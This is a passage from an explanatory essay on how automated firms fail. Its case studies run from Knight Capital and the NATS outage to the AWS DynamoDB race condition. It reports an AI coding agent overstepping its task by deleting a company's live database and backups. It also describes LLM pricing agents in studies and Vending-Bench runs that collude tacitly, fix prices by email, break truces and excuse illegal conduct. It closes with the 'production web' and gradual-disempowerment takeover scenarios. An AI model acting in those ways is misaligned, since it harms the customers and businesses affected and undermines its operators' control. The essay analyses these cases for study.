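Rough arithmetic supports the employees' account. Zillow went from an average profit of almost 6 percent per home in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5 to 7 percent, a swing of 11 to 13 percentage points. If the add-ons averaged 7 or 8 percent, they could account for more than half of that swing. This probably overstates their effect, because the original offers had been too low in the spring and some increase was justified.

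It is also unclear whether the add-ons were a human decision. A 2024 court order, reprinted in Zillow's *Appendix* (2026) to its Supreme Court petition, summarises the allegation that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's prices. But the analyst with the $800,000 home believed the add-ons reflected the machine-learning team's view of where prices would be in 60 to 90 days. Zillow's lawyers argued that these adjustments were no different from changes to its pricing models. The case settled before a trial could resolve this.

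Zillow's rivals Opendoor and Offerpad also used algorithms to help buy homes during the boom, and they continued after Zillow quit. Both reported record revenue for the third quarter of 2021, but both lost money. The Real Deal (2021) blamed Zillow's failure on hubris rather than machines, and BloombergQuint similarly concluded that the tools mattered less than how Zillow used them.

That seems right, but Zillow's case is weak evidence for relying on human judgement. Its software made the first mistake by underestimating the boom. Executives who could intervene then probably made things worse by pursuing a volume target, and the analysts who saw the new mistake could not stop it.

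### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest's failure had less to do with forecasting. Its crew-scheduling software had to handle far more changes at once than it could manage.

A severe winter storm hit the United States during the Christmas travel season. Southwest Airlines' chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, told senators that staff in Denver and Chicago, the airline's two busiest markets, could not complete their shifts (quoted in Audacy's *U.S. Senators grill Southwest Airline bosses over holiday meltdown*). Southwest also had too little de-icing equipment, and when planning for a bad storm, its managers had misjudged how many planes they could de-ice.

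The airline used separate programs for planes and crews. According to written evidence published by the Senate Commerce Committee, apparently from the pilots' union, a program nicknamed "the Baker" rearranged aircraft and passengers after a cancellation but did not properly account for the crews. A second program, SkySolver, then had to find pilots and flight attendants for the new plan.

Suppose the storm cancels a flight from Denver to Chicago. The Baker finds another plane for the next flight out of Chicago, but the crew scheduled for that flight is still in Denver. SkySolver has to find a replacement crew, which may leave a later flight without one. This is manageable on an ordinary day. But if a storm creates 500 crew changes an hour and the software can solve 300, it will be 2,000 changes behind after ten hours. By then, some of its solutions will rely on crews who are no longer in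 the right place. These figures are invented, but Koenig reports that Watterson similarly said the storm required more changes than the software could handle.

Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million* (Berger, 2023). Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown* reports that the disruption was too large for the airline's staff and automated messages to handle, and that more than a million passengers did not get proper notice of delays and cancellations. Southwest set up a web page for refunds and paid most of them quickly, but thousands of people who made small mistakes on the form did not get their money promptly.

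Southwest paid passengers over $600 million, and the government imposed a $140 million penalty, 30 times larger than any previous penalty for breaking consumer protection rules (U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023)). Only $35 million of the penalty was cash for the government. About $90 million was to compensate future passengers, according to NewsNation's *Southwest fined record $140M over 2022 holiday meltdown* (2023).

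The weather can't fully explain this, because many other airlines recovered quickly from the same storm, as Senator Maria Cantwell noted when she opened the Senate Commerce Committee's *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023) hearing. The software was also only part of the problem. Watterson named the lack of de-icing equipment first and said the software made the problem worse, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘We messed up’ in holiday travel meltdown* (2023).

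Underinvestment is a more convincing explanation for Southwest's slow recovery. The pilots' union had warned about crew scheduling for years. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Baldwin (2023), a group of senators pointed out that Southwest had spent over $11 billion buying back shares between 2011 and 2020 and paid another $1.8 billion in dividends. Those sums don't show what a better scheduling system would have cost or whether it would have handled the disruption. But after the meltdown, Southwest planned to spend $1.3 billion on its computer systems.

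Requiring a person to approve each crew change would have slowed down a process that was already too slow. People could have helped more by acting earlier. They could have replaced the software, bought more de-icing equipment, or cancelled more flights before the storm arrived to keep the number of changes within the software's limits.

### Noticing a shift and responding to it

Software can often detect a sudden change without human help. A common method is the tracking signal, which adds up recent forecast errors and divides the total by the usual size of an error. When the forecast is working, overestimates and underestimates cancel out and the signal stays near zero. Planners often set an alarm to go off when it reaches about 4.

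Suppose the forecast in the shop with the four-week lead time is usually off by 10 units. When demand jumps to 200 in week two, the error is 100 and the signal rises to about 10, so the software can raise an alarm before it places the order for 350. But the alarm only shows that the forecast has stopped working, not whether the jump in demand will last.

Zillow's unexpectedly large profits were an even clearer warning, and its managers noticed them within a few months. Deciding what to do was harder. One response was a new version of the Zestimate, launched in June 2021, that used a neural network to react faster to market trends. This is a bit like raising the shop's 30 percent. It could help Zillow keep up with a boom but not predict when the boom would end.

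Newer systems may be better at identifying what has changed. One promising approach is to pair a language model with an ordering formula. This combination did best in the simulations by Baek and colleagues, but a real firm may face a change that nobody thought to test.

Outside information should help with a shift like a new import tariff. Customers who hear about the tariff may buy early and then stop, so sales appear to be growing until it takes effect. An agent that reads the news could flag the extra sales to the ordering software as probably temporary. It could also misjudge the news, and in the shop's case a wrong guess could mean 500 units too many or too few.

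The shop could limit that risk by splitting its order. In week two, it would order the 200 units it needs to replace in either case and keep its target at 500 while someone finds out why demand has doubled. If the rival has closed for good, the shop would order the other 500 in week three, along with that week's 200. Waiting delays those 500 units by a week, but it keeps the shop from ordering stock it doesn't need if the rival reopens.

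## What happens when the automation itself breaks down?

At Amazon, Zillow and Southwest, the trouble began when conditions changed around the software. Automation can also break down on an ordinary day because of a faulty update, an unusual input or an attack. In most of the cases below, the system made far too many decisions for people to prevent the failure by approving each one. They had a better chance of preventing it when they checked changes to the software, and they did almost all of the repair work. They could salvage more when they understood the system better and could run more of the business without it.

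### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault caused it to make unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

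The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. For an order of 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100 each. It had to count the shares as it bought them to stop at 1,000.

The problem took nine years to build up:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature of SMARS called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted the shares to another part of SMARS. Power Peg could no longer detect that an order was complete, and nobody retested it.
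3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

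The first orders with the flag arrived on the morning of 1 August. Seven servers processed them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending out smaller orders without detecting that it had bought enough. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own.

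Starting at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have warned staff, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had not connected the limit to any software that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

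Knight's technology staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old Power Peg code to handle the orders there as well. SMARS remained connected to the market throughout. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

A person could easily have approved the software update, though not the individual trades, which averaged about 1,500 a second. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the event. That check would have taken one technician a short time, and it would have required human oversight only of changes to the system, not of its decisions.

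Faster intervention could also have reduced the loss. The $460 million loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so disconnecting SMARS after five minutes might have limited it to around $50 million. This figure is rough because the loss also depended on how share prices moved. An automatic stop could have acted even sooner.

Knight had already had a smaller loss in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not investigate whether its other systems could send out bad orders. After the larger loss, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under a rule on trading controls.

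### One flight plan stops two systems

Knight Capital had nothing that could take over from SMARS, its automated order router, or stop it. British air traffic control had a complete backup for its flight-planning software, but the backup failed within seconds of the main system.

NATS controls civilian flights over the United Kingdom. Its controllers need a plan for every flight, and a program called FPRSA-R prepares these plans by working out which part of each route is in UK airspace. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, the program stopped. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, commissioned an independent panel to find out why. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the problem to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

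A flight plan lists waypoints, named points along the route. The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol had added waypoints to this plan, as it routinely does. FPRSA-R found the point where the plane would enter UK airspace, then searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in northern France, which has the code DVL.

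The original plan did contain the code DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program had therefore produced a route on which the flight left the UK long before it arrived. It treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that it would not send controllers false information. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same mistake and disconnected itself too, all within about 20 seconds.

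This was a common-mode failure, like the one that affected Claudius and its AI chief executive. The two systems were in separate rooms and had separate power supplies and data feeds, which protected them against a broken server or a cut cable, but they ran the same software, so the same software fault could affect both.

Suppose an automated system and its backup each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day. If the failures are independent, both systems will fail on the same day about once in a million days. If every failure comes from an input that their shared software can't process, they will fail together about once in 1,000 days, and the backup will add no protection.

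The fault was hard to find in advance. None of the more than 15 million flight plans that FPRSA-R had processed since 2018 contained this combination of waypoints. In a design document, NATS had described how to handle duplicate names, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that part when it wrote the code. Testing did not reveal the omission.

#### Sixty plans an hour

Staff could still enter flight plans by hand. They had seven terminals, which NATS normally used to correct the few plans that the software rejected. Staff could process about 60 plans an hour this way, compared with the 700 to 800 that the software processed in a busy hour.

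The controllers' system also held the next four hours of flight plans, but these became less accurate by the minute as flights changed their speed, height and departure time. Staff had to spend much of their typing time updating flights already in the air. NATS therefore began to limit departures from Europe and neighbouring regions well before the four hours were up, as the timeline in the company's own investigation (NATS) shows.

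| Time | State of the repair | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop | No special limit |
| 11:00 | A specialist engineer is driving to the site | 360 |
| 12:30 | Attempts at a full restart have failed | 60 |
| 13:00 | The manufacturer has just found a way round the fault | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 18:03 | Operations are back to normal | No special limit |

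The repair was slow partly because the bad flight plan was still at the front of a queue. Whenever engineers reconnected FPRSA-R, it received the same plan and shut down again. The engineer with the right expertise was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site for a restart he could not do remotely.

NATS called the manufacturer at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. By 12:58, the manufacturer had told staff how to move the waiting messages to a separate queue, although nobody yet understood what was wrong with the plan. The panel noted that no single person was in charge of the whole incident.

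The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total. About three-quarters of the day's planned flights still operated, and NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure. Manual work protected safety well, but traffic moved far below the normal rate.

Anyone looking at a map could have seen that North Dakota was the wrong place to leave British airspace. But having people check every plan would have cut traffic to the level of the manual fallback. It would have been better for the software to set aside the one plan it could not process and refer it to a person. NATS told the panel this was impossible because of the way the error occurred and because the software could not determine whether other plans were affected. The manufacturer did concede that, with hindsight, the backup should not have been designed to receive a plan that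 had already stopped the main system.

NATS also calculated that about 200 extra staff, working in shifts during the busiest seven months of the year, could manually provide 80 percent of the software's capacity for £10.75 million a year. Even if they could prevent the entire cost of an outage like this one, the expense would pay off only if such outages happened at least once every seven to nine years. The panel agreed that this was not worth it, partly because so much typing would introduce more errors. Calling the manufacturer at nine in the morning would have cost almost nothing and might have saved several hours.

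### Two programs collide at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and data storage to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, its DynamoDB database service became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and the disruption lasted until the following afternoon.

The failure was in the Domain Name System (DNS), which programs use to look up the numerical address of a service. DynamoDB runs on a large, changing group of machines, so AWS had automated the updates to its address record. One program, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan listing the machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently looked for new plans and published them. AWS used three so that updates could continue if one failed.

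AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of the Enactors got in each other's way:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to publish it, but ran unusually slowly.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. The second Enactor quickly published one of the newest.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
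4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one that was now in use.

This left DynamoDB's address record empty and the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from publishing another plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Each Enactor's actions were reasonable on their own, but the order in which they happened caused the damage, unlike at NATS, where two copies of a program made the same mistake. A single Enactor would have prevented this collision, but AWS would have had no spare if that Enactor broke down.

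Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes, by 12:38 a.m., and restored the addresses by 2:25. Along the way, they had to repair some of their internal tools. For most of that time, another automated system wrongly blocked customers from opening support cases.

Restoring DynamoDB then exposed a second problem. The software that manages AWS's rented servers had lost contact with many of the machines and now tried to reconnect to all of them. There were so many that attempts expired before the software could complete them, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting parts of the software, which brought the machines back by 5:28.

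Even then, a backlog of network updates made some healthy machines appear faulty, and automatic checks kept taking them out of service and putting them back. At 9:36, engineers turned off the automatic removals, and connections recovered. The event lasted about 14 and a half hours.

The outage also affected businesses that had no part in running the automation. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*. Callers to companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. Customers with a copy of their database in another region could still use it, but for many others the practical choice was to wait.

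Requiring a person to approve each address change would probably have made no difference. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of address records, and AWS updates them frequently. Even a careful reviewer would have seen the old plan as an ordinary list of addresses and its deletion as an ordinary clean-up. A check that blocks the deletion of any plan in use would have been a better defence.

People shortened the outage, at several points by restricting or turning off automation. Afterwards AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

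### Working by hand at Asahi and Jaguar Land Rover

AWS's engineers could restore its service within a day, but when a cyberattack disables a company's systems, recovery can take months. In the meantime, the company needs to be able to operate by hand. Attacks on the Japanese brewer Asahi and the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in September 2025 showed how much this ability can vary between companies.

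Asahi's systems began to fail at about seven in the morning on 29 September, and its staff found encrypted files. An attacker had broken in about ten days earlier and had been exploring the company's servers, mostly outside working hours. Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026) reports that, to stop the attack from spreading, the company disconnected its network four hours after the disruption began and isolated its data centre. This also cut staff off from all the business systems in the data centre.

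The cyberattack on Asahi did not directly affect its production systems. Many breweries stopped anyway because the company could not process or ship orders, according to Drinks Intel. *Asahi Resumes Beer Supplies in Japan After Crippling Hack* (Matsuyama and Hasebe, 2025) reports that most of Asahi's 30 Japanese plants stopped for a time.

Within days, Asahi's staff were taking orders by hand, over the phone and by fax (The Independent). All six breweries restarted on 2 October, at first making only the company's best-selling beer, Super Dry. This was sensible because one product is much easier to track on paper than several hundred.

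The fallback worked far better for beer than for soft drinks. In October, Asahi's beer sales were down nearly 10 percent from a year earlier, while its soft-drink sales were down about 40 percent. Jiji Press' *Asahi Breweries Sales Down 10 Pct after Cyberattack* (2025) attributes the difference to the early return of Super Dry and to the soft-drink company having several major products.

Manual work did not get Asahi back to normal, however. The beer company's revenue for October through December was a little over 80 percent of the previous year's, so the later months were apparently worse than October. Electronic ordering returned in early December, about nine weeks after the attack, and delivery times did not return to normal until February 2026.

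JLR could do much less by hand. It shut down all its global systems in response to the cyber attack, and its British factories stopped for five weeks from 1 September, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. JLR (2025) said that staff set up a help desk for suppliers and a manual system for paying them. Otherwise, some suppliers would have waited even longer to be paid for parts they had already delivered.

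JLR restored its systems in stages. Its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) shows that by 25 September the company had increased its capacity to process invoices, brought back the system for selling vehicles to dealers, and begun to return its spare-parts centre to full operation. These steps brought in cash and kept customers' cars on the road while the factories were idle. On 8 October, workers began returning to the engine and battery plants, the body and paint shops, and the centre that supplies parts to the factories, and the assembly lines restarted after that.

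Production did not return to normal until mid-November. JLR (2025) put the direct cost of the attack at £196 million for the quarter ending in September. In the following quarter, its sales to dealers were 43.3 percent lower than a year earlier, although JLR (2026) attributed part of the fall to the planned end of older Jaguar models. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack cost the country's economy £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations (Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*).

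The difference between the two companies probably has more to do with their products than with how hard their staff worked. A clerk can write down an order for 500 crates of Super Dry and ask a driver to deliver it. A car factory has to get thousands of different parts to the right place in the right sequence, and clerks could not easily coordinate that by phone.

Human approval of orders or production plans would not have prevented either attack. Someone monitoring the network might have noticed Asahi's intruder during those ten days. The company has since automated more of its security monitoring. In response to the attacks, people disconnected the systems, which stopped much of the business, but it is hard to say how much further the attacks would have spread otherwise. After the disconnection, people clearly reduced the loss at Asahi.

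To do this in an emergency, a company needs records that staff can read when the computers are down and people who still know the work, since operators tend to lose skills they no longer use. The oat milk shop could manage with a printed phone number for its supplier and an owner who remembers that it sells about 20 cartons a day. A fully automated firm with no employees would have to find and train people during the crisis. Asahi now plans regular recovery drills, and Asahi Group Holdings also promises new backup and business continuity plans in *Investigation Results and Future Measures on Cyberattack Data Exposure* (2025).

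### A coding agent deletes a company's database

AI agents can bring down a live business system without any outside attack. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how an agent deleted the company's main database and the attached backups with a single command in April 2026. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

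An AI agent from Cursor was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system that programmers use for testing, when it deleted a company's entire database. The deletion took about nine seconds and led to 30 hours of disruption, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The agent had access to a digital key whose broad permissions let it reach beyond the test copy. The hosting company, Railway, would delete stored data on command without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so deleting the volume destroyed both. The backup at NATS had the same weakness, since it protected against some faults but not the one that occurred.

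Crane had a stake in who was blamed, since his company had chosen the agent and the hosting service. But the weaknesses he pointed to would have been dangerous even if a careful human programmer had been doing the work.

PocketOS began to rebuild its records by hand. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an early entry in a database of AI incidents, lists significant data loss, but 6abc reported that Crane and Railway later said the data had been restored.

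Here, a human in the loop probably would have prevented the loss. Companies rarely need to delete a live database, so requiring approval each time would be little burden. A human on the loop would have been almost useless, because nine seconds is too little time to notice, understand and stop the command.

The approval request would have to state plainly that the command would delete live customer data, and even then someone with approval fatigue could accept it. A key that worked only in the test copy would have protected the data better, because it would not depend on anyone's attention. A recent backup with a different hosting company could have reduced the disruption to roughly the time needed to copy the data back, though it would not have stopped the deletion.

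## What can go wrong when automated firms deal mainly with each other?

The failures at Knight Capital and PocketOS each began inside a single company, where a careful check could have caught them. When automated firms react to each other, the harm can come from how their rules combine, as in the bullwhip effect.

### A biology book for $23 million

In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones for more than $1.7 million each. Eisen worked out the cause by watching the prices change, as he explains in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

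Two booksellers were using software that based each price on the other's. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, prices double about every three days, and a book that starts at $135 passes $23 million in 51 days. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's fell to $134.97 in response.

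Both rules had a plausible purpose. It seems profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and had to charge enough to buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit.

The product of the two multipliers determines how prices move in such a loop. Prices rise without limit if the product is above one and stay the same if it is exactly one. If it is below one, they fall until a seller reaches its minimum price. If profnath had used a multiplier of 0.75, the product would have been about 0.95 and each round would have cut prices by about 5 percent.

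Prices can also settle by themselves if each seller takes account of something fixed, such as its costs. Suppose one seller charges $20 plus half the rival's price, and the other charges $10 plus 60 percent of the rival's price. Because the product of the multipliers, 0.3, is less than 1, the prices settle at about $35.71 and $31.43 wherever they start.

An employee at bordeebook could have studied its pricing rule carefully and found nothing wrong, because the danger depended on a number in another company's software. But anyone who looked at the price itself would have seen the problem, and a price cap at either company would have stopped the spiral.

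### The flash crash

Feedback loops in financial markets can do serious damage before anyone has time to look into them. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the US futures regulator traced the crash partly to a program selling a huge number of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market. The program set its selling pace by trading volume and ignored the price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

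This loop grows under the same condition as the book prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program sells one contract for every ten that others trade. If each contract it sells then changes hands 12 times, one sale leads to 1.2 more and the selling accelerates, but if each changes hands only five times, one sale leads to 0.5 more and the selling dies down.

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Researchers still disagree about how much the selling program contributed to the fall, but the pause worked without anyone having to identify the cause because it applied to every trader at once. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares too.

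### High prices without an agreement

Customers are less likely to notice when competing programs settle on prices that are only somewhat too high. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that this could happen with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and continually updates its estimate of the reward from each. Their programs learned to punish a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually returned to high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that such programs need long, costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. Language models need no extra training to set a price, so the researchers tested whether these models would also collude.

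Two agents built on GPT-4 each set a price in 300 consecutive periods. They could see both prices and their own sales and profit, and could leave notes for themselves. They could not communicate, and nobody told them that their rival was a machine. In the basic version, where a unit costs $1 to make, each firm sells

100 × A ÷ (A + B + 1) units

Here A is e^((2 − own price)/0.25), B is the same expression with the rival's price, and the 1 accounts for customers who buy from neither firm. The formula gives these profits per period:

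| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47, the competitive price | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| Both charge $1.92, the price a monopolist would set | $33.8 | $33.8 |
| First firm charges $1.65, second charges $1.92 | $41.0 | $19.7 |

A firm that undercuts a rival charging $1.92 therefore earns about $7 extra in the first period. If this starts a price war that lowers both firms' prices to $1.47, each loses more than $11 in every period the war lasts. An agent that expects retaliation has good reason to keep its price high.

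Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore different strategies. The first also told it to avoid anything that undermined profitability, and the second reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both. Profits were close to those of a monopoly with the first set, and the average price was $1.69 with the second. GPT-5.2, tested with the first set in February 2026, averaged $1.79.

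A manager could reasonably approve either set of instructions. The researchers also told agents to prefer profit now over profit later, which in theory should weaken the threat of a price war. Prices hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

To test whether the agents' written concerns about price wars affected their prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a warning about price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on average. Replacing the plans with a sentence recommending undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. This is good evidence that the written concerns are one cause of the high prices, though the effect is modest.

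The agents' actual retaliation was also mild. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the first instructions lowered its own by only about 1 cent in the next period. When agents with different instructions faced each other, the one with the second instructions charged less and earned more. A real firm could presumably undercut a complacent competitor in the same way, which makes tacit collusion look less stable than the main results suggest. Even in those mixed pairs, however, both prices stayed above the competitive level.

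Similar behavior appears in other settings. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, some agents bid well below what the item was worth to them. This suggests that automated buyers could also hold down what they pay suppliers. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents choosing how much of several products to sell divided the market between them.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, and research cited by Fish and colleagues found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Better forecasts or more precise targeting of customers could explain the difference without collusion.

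Ordinary human oversight within a firm is poorly suited to catching this problem. A manager who reviews a price of $1.79 sees healthy profits and no suspicious messages, while the harm falls on customers outside the firm. Asking the model doesn't help much either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but regulators still have to find the problem before they can act on it.

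### Price agreements by email

Fish and colleagues did not let their agents communicate, but agents in Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' vending simulation, can email each other. Several have used email to fix prices openly. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that the model then praised its own "pricing coordination".

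The instructions encouraged ruthless behavior by directing agents to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance after a year. For at least one model, the instructions also included a threat to shut down agents that earned too little, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety testing.

Models differed in how often they colluded. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose price agreements across five runs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 finished last in the competition despite colluding.

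Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it was risky and probably against the rules. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* interprets this as fear of punishment, in contrast to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appealed to ethics. A model that avoids cheating only because it expects to be caught may need more supervision than one that objects to cheating.

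Agents also cheated each other. In the contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 to undercut them, according to Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus 5 had identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar deals.

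These runs show that capable models can propose illegal agreements without anyone suggesting them, even when they know the law. We can't infer from them how often agents would do so in real shops. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 often excused its conduct by saying that no real people were involved, and the agents were told to do whatever it takes, an instruction few companies would give an employee. The runs also had no human comparison group, and people fix prices too.

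Collusion by email leaves a record. A firm could have software or a person check its agents' messages to competitors, since most honest shops would need to send very few. This check would have found nothing in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, where the agents exchanged no messages.

### The production web

Some researchers think that automated firms could eventually cause a much larger failure. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells the story of a "production web", which develops roughly like this:

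1. Companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job. Those that refuse fall behind.
2. Automated companies make deals faster than other firms, so they increasingly trade with each other. Together, companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing can keep going with no input from outside.
3. They improve their own software and replace their remaining workers, with generous retirement packages.
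4. People receive plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing and find it hard to prove that anyone has been harmed.
5. Even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time it becomes clear that they don't, everyone depends on them and nobody can shut them down.
6. The companies use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, until people die out.

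Critch tells several versions. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators try harder to keep up, but countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and stricter countries relax theirs. Every version ends the same way because competition pushes companies in the same direction. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will still get there if one person wanders off. Similarly, fixing or closing one company would leave all the others under the same pressure.

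The story shows how the steps might fit together, but it is not evidence that they will happen. Amazon's automated buying gives some support to the first step. The second has very little support so far, since even the agents in Andon Labs' shops buy from ordinary suppliers and sell to people. The step from "nobody understands these companies" to "they use up the drinking water" needs an explanation of why the interests of the companies' owners would stop mattering.

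### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, try to supply that explanation. They argue that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and government even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The economic part of their case runs as follows:

1. The economy serves people largely because it needs them. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent.
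2. AI could replace people in nearly all kinds of work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move to others.
3. Competition will punish firms that keep strict human oversight.
4. As wages shrink, people lose the money with which they influence what firms produce, and strikes lose their force.
5. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens.
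6. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because rich companies can influence both laws and public opinion.

In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, but no longer decide much. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because automated industries outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. They quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control, but this is a personal judgement, and nobody has a good way to calculate such a number.

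The figures in the first premise describe today's economy accurately, but they don't prove that firms or governments would neglect people who stopped working. The closest historical evidence comes from states funded mainly by oil, which tend to depend less on their citizens and be less accountable to them. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was already a democracy when it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when citizens lose one source of leverage, though in no country have citizens lost every source at once.

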